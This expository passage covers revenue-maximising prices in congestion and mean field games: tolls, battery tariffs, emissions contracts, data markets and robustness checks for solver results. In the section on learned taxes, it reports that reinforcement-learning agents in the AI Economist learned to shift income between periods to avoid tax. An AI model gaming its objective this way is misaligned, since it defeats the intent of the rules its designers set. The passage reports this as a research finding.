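On the uncongested roads, adding a cost of δ per thousand users gives f = 5 + (10 − τ)/(2δ), cut off at 0 and 10. With δ = 0.01 the operator keeps all the drivers at tolls up to 9.9 and collects 99 at that toll, as with slight congestion. At a toll of exactly 10 the drivers are tied between the roads and split evenly for every δ, which is halfway between the optimistic and pessimistic conventions.

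### Where the steps stop

Most of these methods guarantee a stationary point, where the slope is zero or, at a kink, changes sign. On the original two roads, the only stationary point with traffic on the tolled road is the best toll, 15. But every toll above 30 is also stationary, because the tolled road is empty and a small change in the toll brings no drivers back, so a search that starts at 35 stays there.

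Different values of time add more stopping points. In the earlier example with 8 thousand drivers who value an hour at 12 euros and 2 thousand who value it at 24, gradient steps that are short enough lead to three different results:

- From a toll below 4.80 euros, they end at the lower of the two revenue peaks, at 3 euros.
- From a toll between 4.80 and 12 euros, they end at the higher peak, at 9.60 euros.
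- Above 12 euros the road is empty and the toll doesn't move.

Revenue peaks at a kink, at a toll of 9.60 euros. It rises by 2 thousand euros per euro of toll just below the kink and falls by 6 thousand per euro just above it. If the operator moves the toll by 0.1 euros for each thousand euros of slope, the toll climbs in steps of 0.2 euros, crosses 9.60, drops by about 0.6 and starts climbing again. If the steps shrink over time, the toll settles at the kink, which is one reason BIG Hype uses shrinking steps for general games.

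At a kink, J has no single value. Grontas and colleagues show that for games with quadratic costs and linear limits, the sensitivity iteration still converges, to a value consistent with the slopes on either side. For other games, their proof assumes that the search lands exactly on a kink only finitely many times. They note that BIG Hype could in principle stop at the worst price in a neighbourhood, but conjecture that the errors in its hypergradients make this less likely.

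*A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm* (Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi, 2026) gives an update that is attracted to a stationary point only if the curvature there shows that both the leader and the follower are at a local optimum. In 500 random trials it always reached such a point, in a median of 26 iterations, compared with 456 for the next-fastest methods that also always succeeded. However, each iteration inverts a matrix of second derivatives, and the method handles only one follower, so it doesn't yet suit a large game.

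A curvature check cannot reveal a better optimum elsewhere. *Differentiable Bilevel Programming* gives an example from the small Hearn test network, where a city sets tolls to reduce delay. The best tolls on two roads leave 97.6 per cent of the avoidable delay, while adding a toll on a third road can cut that to 73.1 per cent. All three gradient methods, started from zero tolls, stopped at the two-road solution.

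A better starting point may not help. In the case with two toll roads, two of the three methods started from one heuristic's suggested tolls and ended with 3 per cent more avoidable delay than with no tolls.

When the objective has several peaks, Li and colleagues suggest running many quick searches with T = 0 or 1 from random starting points, then a careful search near the best result. A toll company needs a larger T. At T = 0 it expects no response from drivers and raises the toll until the road is empty, and at T = 1 it still charges 23.1 on the two roads instead of 15.

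### When to search without gradients

With one or two prices, the operator can solve the game at many price levels. This sweep finds every peak wider than the spacing between levels and works even where the objective has kinks or jumps. Each solve can start from the previous equilibrium. Sweeps of this kind found the best known tolls for the Hearn network. The number of price combinations grows too fast for a sweep to be practical with many more prices.

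Random search explores more widely but is slow. On Sioux Falls, dual annealing took 75 times as long as the gradient method to match its result. On Chicago Sketch, it found a worse plan in 37 hours than the gradient method found in 81 minutes.

Gradient-free search is also the natural choice when the operator can't differentiate the players' responses, for example because chargers are either on or off, or because the equilibrium comes from a simulator that the operator can run but not inspect. To estimate a slope, the operator can move all prices a little in a random direction, solve the game again and compare revenue. This takes two equilibria however many prices there are, and both must be precise. On the two roads, raising the toll from 14 to 14.1 adds only 0.063 to revenue, so an error of five drivers in one equilibrium can turn the gain into an apparent loss. Larger price changes reduce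 this problem, but the estimate then averages the slope over a wider range of prices.

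## Pricing players who plan over time

In the games so far, each player makes one choice at given prices. Even the electric-car owners choose a whole day's charging at once. But a household with a battery, a farm that cuts its emissions or a worker who saves makes decisions repeatedly, and the best choice today depends on tomorrow's prices and on what everyone else does in the meantime. The operator therefore has to announce prices for the whole period, or a rule that generates them, and the players respond with plans.

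### A crowd of batteries

Suppose many households own identical batteries. Charging or discharging at *a* kilowatts causes wear that costs *a*²/2 cents an hour. Each battery has to end the day as full as it began. The basic price is 7 cents per kilowatt-hour for twelve night hours and 13 cents for twelve day hours. The price rises by 2 cents for each kilowatt the average battery is buying and falls by 2 cents for each kilowatt it is selling.

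Wang, Wu Fung and Nurbekyan (2025), in *A primal-dual price-optimization method*, derive the best plan for a trader of this kind. If holding the asset costs nothing, the price plus the marginal cost of trading stays constant over time, so here a household charges at a rate equal to the day's average price minus the current price.

If no one else traded, a household would charge at 3 kilowatts by night and discharge at 3 by day. But if everyone did this, the night price would rise to 13 and the day price would fall to 7, so everyone would be charging at the higher price and discharging at the lower one. If everyone trades at 1 kilowatt, the prices are 9 and 11, the average is 10, and each household's best rate is also 1 kilowatt.

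This is the equilibrium of a mean field game, which has to meet two conditions:

1. Each player's plan is the best response to the path that the crowd takes over time.
2. When all players follow their plans, the crowd takes that path.

A Wardrop equilibrium meets the same conditions at a single moment. Lasry and Lions, and independently Huang, Caines and Malhamé, introduced mean field games. In general the crowd's path is the distribution of players' situations and actions at each moment, because players have different luck. One household's battery may fail and another may have guests, but in a very large crowd such private shocks average out, so each player can plan against a predictable path even though no single player's future is predictable.

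### The operator's problem

The operator chooses the price path with the best result, subject to the crowd's path being an equilibrium at those prices. Suppose the battery tariff's operator buys power wholesale at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour at night and 12 during the day. To make households trade at a rate of *a* kilowatts, the night price must be *a* cents below the average of 10 and the day price *a* cents above it. The operator then earns 2 − *a* cents on each kilowatt-hour the batteries buy or sell, or *a*(2 − *a*) cents an hour per household. This is highest at *a* = 1, so the tariff above is the best one.

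The operator loses money trading with the batteries, since it sells to them at 9 cents and buys back at 11. It profits only because the power it buys back would have cost 12 cents on the wholesale market. Passing on the full wholesale price difference would double the energy that the batteries shift and save the most money after accounting for battery wear, but the operator would earn nothing.

A grid company that only wants the batteries to absorb a given solar surplus has an easier problem. Wang and colleagues study markets in which total trade must match a given supply at every moment, and prove that the market-clearing prices minimise a convex function of the price path, even if the players' own costs aren't convex. For any fixed plan, a player's cost is linear in prices, and the lowest of many linear functions is concave. The function to minimise subtracts this lowest cost, so it is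 convex. Revenue lacks this structure because it multiplies prices by the players' response to them.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

The operator often sees players' results but not their effort. A government that pays farms to cut emissions can measure the cuts, but it can't tell a farm's effort from good weather. Economists call this moral hazard. *A tale of a Principal and many many Agents* (Elie, Mastrolia and Possamaï, 2016) solves the problem for a continuum of identical players who affect one another. The operator offers each player a payment that may depend on the whole record of that player's results, and the players settle into a mean field equilibrium.

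To solve the problem directly, the operator would have to search over every possible payment rule and solve a mean field game for each one. Elie and colleagues avoid this by tracking each player's promised value, which is the payment the player can still expect minus the cost of the effort still to come. In the simplest case, this value rises as the player exerts effort, since the contract still has to compensate for that effort. It also changes by Z for each unit of difference between the actual results and those expected from the player's effort.

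Z measures how much the player gains from better results, so it determines how hard the player works. The operator can therefore choose a starting value that players will accept and a rule for Z, let the promised value evolve, and pay each player whatever that value is on the last day. It doesn't have to write a contract first and then compute the response. Elie and colleagues prove that this produces every contract that players would accept and that has an equilibrium, so the operator loses nothing by searching this way.

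The operator's problem then no longer contains a nested game. The operator controls two quantities for a typical player, results and promised value, whose evolution depends on their distribution across all players. This is called McKean–Vlasov control. The second equilibrium condition becomes part of the equations of motion, and the first holds automatically because effort is the player's best response to Z.

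Suppose a farm that makes effort a for a year cuts emissions by a, plus half the average effort of all farms because they learn from each other, plus noise. Effort costs the farm a²/2, and the government values each unit of cuts at 1. A farm that gains Z per unit chooses a = Z. If the government pays farms just enough to accept, it keeps

1.5Z − Z²/2

per farm, which is highest at Z = 1.5. The best contract pays 1.5 for each measured unit and charges a fixed fee of 2.25. On average a farm cuts 2.25 units, receives 3.375 and spends 1.125 on effort, so it breaks even. The government keeps 1.125 per farm, compared with 1 if it paid exactly what a unit is worth to it.

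It makes sense to pay a farm 1.5 for something worth 1 because its effort also helps its neighbours. The payment is a marginal-cost toll in reverse. It consists of an ordinary price plus a fixed fee, although the government could have chosen a far more complicated rule.

In the main solved example of Elie and colleagues, a player's progress can also speed up later progress. Effort is then highest at the start, because early effort has the most time to produce gains. If progress also depends on the average progress of the other players, the best payment depends on the whole history of results, not just the final total. Noise doesn't change effort, because both sides care only about average outcomes. In an extension, the operator also dislikes uneven pay. If the government deducts half the variance of a farm's payment from its objective, and the noise has a variance of 1, the best rate falls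 from 1.5 to 0.75. Such an operator should therefore offer weaker incentives when its meters are inaccurate.

The same method works when players move between a few states, such as firms with clean or dirty machines. *Finite-State Contract Theory with a Principal and a Field of Agents* (2018) shows that, if costs are quadratic and players care only about their expected pay, the operator's problem reduces to a deterministic one of controlling the share of players in each state.

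If a contract has several equilibria, Elie and colleagues let the operator choose among them, which is the optimistic convention. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, warn that this can be disastrous for the operator if the players settle on a different equilibrium. Their leader instead plans for the worst outcome, which is the pessimistic version of the problem. They include approximate equilibria and then shrink the tolerance to zero, because the set of exact equilibria can change abruptly when the leader's decision changes slightly. Their treatment is partly heuristic, so the pessimistic version remains largely open for random models in continuous time.

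### From the limit back to a finite population

Real populations are finite, and the static results on replacing many players with a continuum don't cover plans made over time. For players who move between a few states, *A Probabilistic Approach to Extended Finite State Mean Field Games* (2018) shows that the plans from the continuum game form an approximate Nash equilibrium when finitely many players use them. The operator's decision needs a separate argument. Elie and colleagues show in their examples that the best contract for N players converges to the best contract for the continuum as N grows, and *Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2023) studies the same question for hidden effort in general.

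An operator cares more about how fast the error shrinks than whether it eventually vanishes. *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games to their Mean Field Limits* (Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit rates for a broad class of games. A leader's state, such as a price level, changes randomly over time, partly under the leader's control. Each of the N followers learns the state after a private delay, just as some customers read about a new tariff weeks after others. Everyone uses the plans from the limit game.

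The rate depends on how many numbers describe a follower's situation. A battery needs one, its charge level, while a household with a car, a heat pump and savings needs more. The result in the first row of the table also requires the followers' starting positions to have finite sixth moments, which rules out frequent extreme values.

| Condition | Bound on the error, up to three numbers | Players needed to halve it | Bound on the error, six numbers | Players needed to halve it |
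|---|---|---|---|---|
| General case | N^(−1/7) | 128 times as many | N^(−2/21) | about 1,450 times |
| The leader's decisions don't affect the size of its own random shocks | N^(−1/6) | 64 times | N^(−1/9) | 512 times |
| Only finitely many possible delays | N^(−1/4) | 16 times | N^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| The crowd adds an average effect to everyone's state | N^(−1/2) | 4 times | N^(−1/2) | 4 times |

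These are upper bounds with unknown constants, so they don't give the error for a population of 2,000. The actual error can be much smaller. In the battery example with ten households, each notices its own effect on the price, and the limit tariff makes them trade at 0.94 kilowatts instead of 1. The operator earns 0.820 cents an hour per household, 1.6 per cent less than the 0.833 it would earn with the best tariff of the same slope. With a hundred households, the loss is 0.02 per cent.

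The guarantee for the leader compares its decision with the alternatives, but it also assumes that followers respond to each one with their limit plans. Each follower could gain only a little by deviating from those plans, but the followers' exact Nash equilibrium might still be far from them and give the leader a different result. In the battery example, the limit plans and the exact equilibrium are close because prices rise with total use. They need not be close in a game where players want to copy one another.

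Bensoussan and colleagues also assume that the limit game has a solution and that the followers' best plans don't grow too fast with the leader's decision. They leave the proof of both to a separate paper. Computing the limit prices would add further error for the operator, which the rates don't include.

### A market for data

Bo, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Data Pricing*, apply the theory to a market with three levels. A buyer announces a price P for data products, a broker responds with a price p for raw data, and many sellers then decide how much to invest in the quality of their data. Both prices may change over time in response to market-wide shocks, but not to shocks that affect only one seller.

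A seller's quality Q changes at the rate

α(m − Q) + βτ, plus random shocks,

where m is average quality and τ is the seller's investment. The first term pulls every seller towards the average, because buyers find it hard to combine data of very uneven quality. The three parties earn, per unit of time:

- seller: apQ − bQ²/2 − cτ²
- broker, per seller: νPm − apm − κ × (average of Q²) − p²/2
- buyer: λm − ρ × (average of Q²) − νPm − P²/2

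The terms p²/2 and P²/2 represent the cost of changing prices, although in this form they charge for high prices and not for changes.

The following numbers are an illustration with simple values: c = 1/4, κ = 1/2, λ = 16, ρ = 4, and 1 for all the other constants. Let Y be the value to a seller of one more unit of quality. The seller invests τ = 2Y, and Y changes at the rate Y + Q − p. Averaged over all sellers, the pull towards the average cancels out, so m grows at the rate 2Y. At a constant price over a long period, a market that starts with zero quality therefore follows

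m = p(1 − e^(−t)).

Quality approaches p, covering 63 per cent of the distance in one unit of time, compared with 76 per cent if the sellers acted together. A seller who improves alone raises the average, which pulls up the other sellers, but gets nothing for that effect.

A constant price can't change the costs that random shocks add, so the shocks can be ignored, and long-run quality is m = p. When the buyer offers P, the broker earns Pp − 2p² and so pays the sellers p = P/4. The buyer anticipates this, earns 4P − P², and offers P = 2. The broker then pays the sellers 0.5, and quality settles at 0.5. If the buyer and the broker were one firm, the sellers' price and quality would both be 1.33, because the broker's margin would no longer hold the price down.

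The solution also requires the broker to keep its promises. Once quality has reached 0.5, the broker earns 0.5 per unit of time. If it then stopped paying, it would earn 0.875 at first, because quality takes time to fall. Sellers who expected this would never have invested. Economists call the plan time-inconsistent, because the best plan on the first day is no longer the best one later. The commuters on the two roads did not face this problem, because their choice one morning did not limit their choice the next. An operator who prices batteries, solar panels or clean machinery needs a contract or a regulator that makes its promises credible.

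Bo and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that the strategies they derive form an approximate equilibrium at all three levels. Neither the buyer, the broker nor any seller can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

### Taxes that a computer learns

These methods need solvable equations. For a tax on a whole economy, where people choose jobs, trade and look for loopholes, an alternative is to simulate the population and let it and the tax setter learn by trial and error.

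In 2020 Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at Salesforce published the best-known attempt, the AI Economist. In its simulated world, a handful of agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. The agents differ in skill, and work takes effort. Each agent is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, meaning it tries actions and repeats those that raise its reward. A planner, which also learns, sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is shared equally. The planner's reward is equality multiplied by productivity.

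The agents' training forms the inner level and the planner's the outer level, much like the players and the operator in the gradient methods. The planner only observes which tax rates led to higher rewards, whereas the gradient methods compute a hypergradient.

Learning on both levels at once is unstable, because each change in taxes changes what the agents should do, and their new behaviour changes what a tax achieves. A planner that settled on a schedule early would be judging it by agents who had not yet learned to respond to it. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first and then phased taxes in. They also kept the planner's choices close to random at the start, so that the agents met many different schedules before the planner began to favour any.

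The learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over the best alternative, a schedule based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the agents had learned to shift income between tax periods to pay less tax. When people played a version of the game, however, the learned taxes did only about as well on this trade-off as the Saez schedule.

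Later work simulates larger populations. Qirui Mi and colleagues, in a project first published in 2024, treat tax policy as a Stackelberg mean field game and solve it by reinforcement learning. Each household responds to a summary of the population rather than to every other household, which allowed simulations of 1,000 households. In 2025 Seth Karten and colleagues presented the LLM Economist, in which up to 100 language-model agents act as workers, with personas based on US census data, and decide how much to work. Another language model proposes tax brackets and revises them based on the results. Karten and colleagues report higher social welfare than under the Saez schedule and describe the outcome as close to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

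None of these simulations comes with a proof that the population is in equilibrium. The strongest evidence is from a simplified one-period economy, where the AI Economist found the tax that is best according to economic theory. In the full simulations, the agents' rewards stop improving, but that can also happen when their learning method fails to find a better plan. The impossibility theorem for game dynamics implies that no reasonable learning process reaches an equilibrium in every game.

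With language models the gap is wider, because a persona doesn't force the model to choose the best response to a given tax. A model that plays a nurse may give a believable number of working hours at every tax rate without responding to the rate as a nurse would. Real people don't optimise perfectly either, so such agents might still predict them well. But the planner's tax is then the best one for those particular agents, and it is a Stackelberg solution only if no agent could do better by changing its plan, which has to be checked separately.

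## Testing the prices before they are used

A price search produces a list of prices and a revenue figure. The figure can be wrong because the search stopped the players' adjustment before it reached equilibrium, grouped together players who differ, or broke ties in the operator's favour. The operator can find most of these faults before charging anyone, often by computing a few more equilibria.

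### Solve the original game again

The operator should hold the prices fixed, solve the original game with all its players to a tight tolerance, and report the revenue from that solution instead of the optimiser's figure.

The two can differ even in the two-road example, where f = 10 − τ/3 thousand drivers pay a toll of τ. Suppose the software chooses toll and traffic together and accepts any traffic whose Beckmann potential is within 0.1 of the minimum. The minimum is about 262, but the potential is so flat near it that this small allowance lets the software put 258 extra drivers on the tolled road. Extra drivers raise revenue, so it adds all 258. It picks a toll of 15.39 and reports revenue of 78.9, while real drivers would bring in 74.95. Such errors don't average out, because an optimiser always uses the allowance in the operator's favour.

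Here the toll is nearly right and loses only 0.05, so a gap between the two figures doesn't prove that the prices are bad. A gap larger than the solver's tolerance can explain is still a sign of failure. To find the cause, the operator can also re-solve the merged game. If the merged game reproduces the optimiser's figure and the full game doesn't, the grouping is at fault. If the full game may have several equilibria, the operator should solve it from several starting points and report the lowest revenue.

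Rounding can also matter, since operators post prices in round numbers. In the example with 8,000 drivers who value an hour at 12 euros and 2,000 who value it at 24, the best toll is 9.60 euros. Rounding it down to 9.50 loses 200 euros, but rounding it up to 10 loses 2,500.

### Compare the revenue with an upper bound

Revenue above a valid upper bound means the code is wrong or the bound is for a different game, such as the merged one. Revenue far below the bound is harder to interpret, because the bound may be loose. On the two roads, the bound that Anjos and Neto derive from the potential is 150, twice the true maximum.

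A quick extra check is to multiply every price by 0.9, then by 1.1, and solve the game each time. If either set of prices is allowed and brings in more revenue, the search stopped too early. On the two roads, tolls of 13.5 and 16.5 both bring in 74.25, against 75 at the best toll of 15. The check requires solving for only two equilibria, however many prices there are, but it can't detect higher revenue at prices further away.

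### Tighten the tolerance

The operator should repeat the search with smaller and smaller tolerances for the players' equilibrium. In the two-road example, the reported revenue falls from 78.9 at a tolerance of 0.1 to 75.4 at 0.001 and 75.01 at one millionth. The excess over 75 shrinks with the square root of the tolerance. If the prices or the revenue jump instead of settling, the result depends on the solver's settings.

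Settling is not proof of a correct result, however. Beck, Bienstock and colleagues (2022), in *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem*, construct an example in which an arbitrarily small tolerance permits an arbitrarily large error in the leader's result. The leader chooses two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which we can take to lie between 1 and 100. A single follower then chooses a chain of numbers y₁ to yₙ and two more, a and b, where a lies between 0 and x₁ and b between −x₂ and x₂. The two sides maximise

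leader: x₁ − 2a + b

follower: y₁ − yₙ(x₁ + x₂ − a − b).

The bracket is never negative, so if yₙ is positive, the follower makes the bracket zero by choosing a = x₁ and b = x₂. The value of yₙ must be positive because y₁ and yₙ must add up to one half and each number in the chain must be at least the square of the one before. If yₙ were zero, every earlier number would be zero too, and the sum could not be one half. The leader therefore earns x₂ − x₁, so it chooses x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 100 and earns 99.

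But repeated squaring makes yₙ tiny. With n = 6 it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ accepts yₙ = 0. With yₙ = 0, the follower's second term vanishes, and any a and b are equally good for the follower. Under the optimistic convention, the solver sets a = 0 and b = x₂, sets both of the leader's numbers to 100, and reports 200 for the leader. The follower's true response gives the leader 0.

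If the leader's numbers can go up to 1,000, the solver reports 2,000 when the correct value is still 0. Adding a seventh number to the chain reduces yₙ to about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, far below the tolerances solvers normally use, so no practical tightening of the tolerance would change the wrong answer. Solving the follower's problem again with the same software doesn't help either, because the software may return any a and b.

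Beck, Bienstock and colleagues advise checking such solutions after computing them. One way is to fix the leader's choice and compute the leader's best and worst results over all responses within the tolerance. At 100 and 100, the best result is 200 and the worst is −200. An operator can run the same check on a price list, and a wide gap between the two results is a sign of failure.

The follower's problem is nonconvex, because its objective multiplies yₙ by a and b, which the follower also chooses. It otherwise looks harmless, since its constraints are convex, all their coefficients are 1, and the follower has exactly one best response to every choice by the leader. Beck, Bienstock and colleagues prove that when both levels are linear, the error is at most proportional to the tolerance under mild conditions. They leave open whether convex problems in general are safe from large errors.

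Congestion games with a strongly convex potential are safe from this kind of error, because the earlier bound of √(2ε/μ) on misplaced traffic goes to zero with the tolerance ε. Dividing the two roads' traffic terms by 100 lowers the convexity constant μ from 3 to 0.03. A tolerance of 0.1 could then misplace up to 2,600 drivers, and a tolerance of one millionth up to 8.

Without congestion, μ is zero and the problem returns in a milder form. At a toll of 10.0001, each driver who stays on the tolled road loses only 0.0001 minutes, so all ten thousand together add 0.001 to the potential. A solver with that tolerance keeps them all there and reports revenue just above 100, although real drivers who noticed the difference would leave and the toll would earn nothing. A tighter tolerance moves the toll closer to 10 but still leaves it above 10. In this case, though, solving the game once more reveals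 the error, and a slightly lower toll corrects it.

Pricing problems can also include players whose own optimization problems are nonconvex. One example is a retailer who buys electricity from the operator and sets the price for its own customers, because its revenue is that price times the quantity it sells. The operator then has to calculate the range of possible results and can't rely on a small tolerance.

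### Allow for players who stop short of their best choice

In the example with n = 6, a follower who chose a = 0 instead of a = 100 would lose about 0.00000002. A real person wouldn't notice, so even with exact arithmetic the leader couldn't count on getting 99.

Drivers overlook much larger differences in cost. *Formulation, existence, and computation of boundedly rational dynamic user equilibrium* (Han, Szeto and Friesz, 2014) traces the idea in traffic models to Mahmassani and Chang, who in 1987 described an "indifference band", a range of costs within which drivers don't switch. Researchers estimate its width from surveys or observed traffic.

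Suppose drivers on the two roads ignore differences of up to 3 minutes. At a toll of 15, any number of drivers between 4 and 6 thousand on the tolled road is then stable, so revenue lies between 60 and 90. Lowering the toll to 13.5 gives the highest guaranteed revenue, 60.75. This is 0.75 more than the guarantee at a toll of 15, but the operator loses 0.75 if drivers respond to even the smallest differences. Changing the toll does little to narrow the range of possible revenue, so the operator should report that range along with the single figure.

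The tolerance should be in minutes or euros, because a ratio can be very large even when the difference is tiny. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (2024) gives an example with two uncongested roads whose travel costs are ε and ε². If drivers ignore differences of up to ε, they may all take the first road. With ε = 0.01, their total cost is then 100 times the minimum, yet each driver loses less than 0.01.

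Planning for drivers who ignore small differences matters much more at a revenue cliff. On the uncongested roads, a toll of 9.99 makes the tolled road only 0.01 minutes better than the free one. If drivers ignore differences of up to 1 minute, they may all stay on the free road, and the toll may earn nothing. A toll of 8.99 guarantees revenue of 89.9. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) studies the general problem, in which the follower may choose any response within δ of the best and the leader plans for the one that is worst for the leader. The inducibility gap is the largest margin by which the leader can make any response the follower's favourite. On the uncongested roads it is 10 minutes, the advantage of the tolled road when the toll is zero. If drivers ignore differences of more than 10 minutes, no toll guarantees any revenue.

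Planning for the exact width of the band is risky as well. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games*, consider a leader who plans for the worst approximate equilibrium of a large population. They show that the leader's loss from an error in the model need not vanish as the error shrinks to zero. For example, on the uncongested roads, an operator who allows for a 1-minute band charges just under 9. If the free road really takes 19.9 minutes instead of 20, the tolled road is only about 0.9 minutes better, and everyone may stay away. However small the error, this can happen if the toll is close enough to 9. Guo and colleagues conclude that the leader needs to be more pessimistic than the model implies. Here the operator could allow for a band of 1.2 minutes and charge 8.8, which guarantees 88.

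### When the operator has promises to keep

An operator may also have to satisfy a condition that depends on what the players do, such as a limit on traffic past a school. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, require such conditions to hold for every response whose objective value is within δ of the follower's best. They still calculate the leader's objective from the best response, but also give a version that protects the objective against near-best responses.

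Their small example shows the cost. The leader wants the smallest x ≥ 0, and the follower wants the largest v, which can be at most 1 + x/10. The leader has promised that v will be at least 1 − x/10. If the follower chooses exactly, x = 0 keeps the promise, with v = 1. A follower who may stop 0.1 short could choose v = 0.9 and break it. The leader has to choose x so that

1 + x/10 − 0.1 ≥ 1 − x/10,

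which gives x = 0.5. The protection costs the leader 0.5, and the cost doubles if the tolerance doubles.

Suppose a contract requires at least 5 thousand drivers to use the tolled road, to keep traffic off the free one. A toll of 15 attracts exactly 5 thousand in equilibrium, but if drivers ignore differences of up to 3 minutes, the number could fall to 4 thousand. A toll of 12 guarantees 5 thousand even then, and its equilibrium revenue is 72, which is 4 per cent less than with a toll of 15. If drivers ignored differences of more than 15 minutes, even a toll of zero couldn't guarantee 5 thousand. Besançon and colleagues call this 15-minute limit the radius of near-optimal feasibility.

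In a test of the ordinary optimistic solutions of 100 linear bilevel problems, the smallest deviation tried was enough to break at least one of the leader's constraints in 57 of the problems. When a robust solution existed, it was usually almost as good for the leader as the optimistic one. But of 1,000 small random problems, 366 had no robust solution at a tolerance of 0.01 and 676 had none at a tolerance of 12.

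These were random linear problems, not toll games, so the percentages don't carry over to roads. The results still suggest that an operator with binding promises should test each one separately. Of the 57 failed solutions, 40 broke only one constraint, and relaxing or renegotiating a single promise may be easier than changing all the prices.

The robust problem also takes longer to solve. Besançon and colleagues replace each promise with a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold, which a solver can handle on small problems. With ten variables on each level, the problems they solved took 207 seconds on average. Checking a price list for one promise is much easier, because the operator only needs to find the worst response within the tolerance.

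### Change the data

An exact solution to a model can still be a poor choice if the model's travel times are wrong. Suppose the operator believes the free road slows by 2 minutes for each extra thousand drivers, but it actually slows by 1. Then f = 10 − τ/2, the best toll is 10 and the maximum revenue is 50. The operator who charges 15 collects 37.5, a quarter less.

| Toll | Revenue if the slope is 2 | Revenue if the slope is 1 |
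|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 12.25 | 72.5 | 47.5 |
| 15 | 75 | 37.5 |

If both slopes are plausible, a toll of 12.25 is a sensible compromise, since it loses about 2.5 in either case.

Some errors matter less. If 11 thousand drivers travel instead of 10 thousand, the best toll rises only to 16, and keeping it at 15 loses 0.3 in revenue. Revenue at 15 is 85 instead of 75, so an error in total demand makes the revenue forecast wrong but barely changes the best toll. A price fails the test if it earns much less under plausible data than the best price for those data would, not merely if its revenue changes.

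An operator can also account for uncertainty while searching for prices. *Robust toll pricing* (2017) considers an operator who doesn't know how users' travel costs other than tolls will vary and has only a record of past tolling periods. The record includes the costs of all roads in each period, so it preserves links between them, such as when rain affects neighbouring roads at the same time.

Suppose the two roads have no congestion, and the tolled road saves 10 minutes on nine mornings out of ten but only 6 on the tenth. If drivers know each morning's times, a toll just under 10 earns nothing on the tenth morning but almost 90 on average. A toll just under 6 earns almost 60 every morning, so an operator who plans only for the worst morning gives up a third of the average revenue.

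Beck and colleagues, whose on/off formulation gives exact tolls on small networks, also model cautious travellers who hedge by allowing for a limited number of roads being slower than usual. Revenue was higher with cautious travellers than with ordinary ones in 27 of 28 versions of a small part of the Sioux Falls network, and the median increase was 28 per cent. The remaining result is inconclusive because the solver ran out of time with an upper bound 61 per cent above its best solution.

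In the smallest version, with four groups of travellers and four toll roads, revenue rose from 6,000 to 8,757, although the same tolls were optimal in both cases. One group switched from a toll-free detour to the direct toll road, and another split between the two. An operator who misjudges how drivers treat risk could therefore set the right tolls and still get the revenue wrong by almost half.

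In the two-road example, drivers' caution can help the operator. If drivers allow an extra 6 minutes for the free road because it is unreliable, the best toll rises from 15 to 18 and revenue rises from 75 to 108. If they allow an extra 6 minutes for both roads, nothing changes, so the operator needs to know which road drivers trust less.

Cautious travellers also make the problem much harder to solve. The solver finished 24 of the 28 ordinary revenue problems within an hour, but only 8 of the robust ones. On the full Sioux Falls network with ten groups, it found no solution to the robust revenue problem. For most networks, it is more practical to choose prices with the ordinary model and recompute the equilibrium with cautious travellers afterwards.

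*Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* describes a stress test for uncertain demand. The test keeps the network fixed and searches a range of possible demands for the pattern that causes the most congestion once drivers reach equilibrium. On average, congestion in the worst case was 11 to 72 per cent higher than at the expected demand, depending on how widely demand could vary.

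That work has no tolls, but the method should suit an operator with a fixed price list. Once the tolls are fixed, revenue is a weighted sum of the traffic on each road, so the operator could use the method to search for the demand pattern that minimises revenue. With linear travel times and 100 groups of travellers, the congestion version took about 5 seconds on a small network. With a more realistic travel-time curve, the solver finished only 21 of 30 problems within two hours.

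### Compare the forecast with real traffic

All these checks compare one calculation with another. Records from real toll roads suggest how far the model itself can be from the truth. Robert Bain compared forecast and actual traffic on 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels in *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (2009), and found that actual traffic averaged 77 per cent of the forecast, with a wide spread. In 2005, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that traffic on 183 road projects, most of them without tolls, was on average slightly higher than forecast, although half of the forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that companies bid for toll concessions, and the company with the most optimistic forecast can offer the most.

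In the two-road example, if traffic is 77 per cent of the forecast, a toll of 15 attracts 3.85 thousand paying drivers instead of 5 thousand, and revenue is 57.75 instead of 75. Correcting the toll recovers little of the loss. If traffic is low because only 8.3 thousand people travel, the best toll is 13.3 and adds 1 to revenue. If it is low because the free road slows down less under traffic than the operator believed, the best toll is 12.2 and adds 3.2. Errors of this size matter more for the finances of a company that borrowed against the forecast than for its choice of toll.

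An operator can tell which explanation is right by counting traffic on the free road, but not from traffic on the tolled road. The free road carries about 4.4 thousand drivers under the first explanation and about 6.2 thousand under the second. The difference matters for the next price change, because at a toll of 20 the first explanation predicts 2.2 thousand paying drivers and the second 1.8 thousand. The operator should therefore count traffic on the free road, starting before the toll begins.

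New York's congestion charge allows a forecast to be compared with the outcome at one price. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reports that drivers pay 9 dollars to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times, and that the money funds public transport. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the charge, began collecting it in January 2025. It had forecast about 500 million dollars of net revenue in the first year and about 13 per cent fewer vehicles entering the zone. By the MTA's count, entries fell by about 11 per cent, and net revenue was somewhat above the forecast. The two errors are consistent, because more drivers than expected kept entering the zone and paying the charge. Regional data published in June 2026 and covered in Metro Magazine's *Q4 Travel Data Reveals Drop in Vehicle Traffic to Manhattan Congestion Zone* (2026) also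 show fewer vehicles entering.

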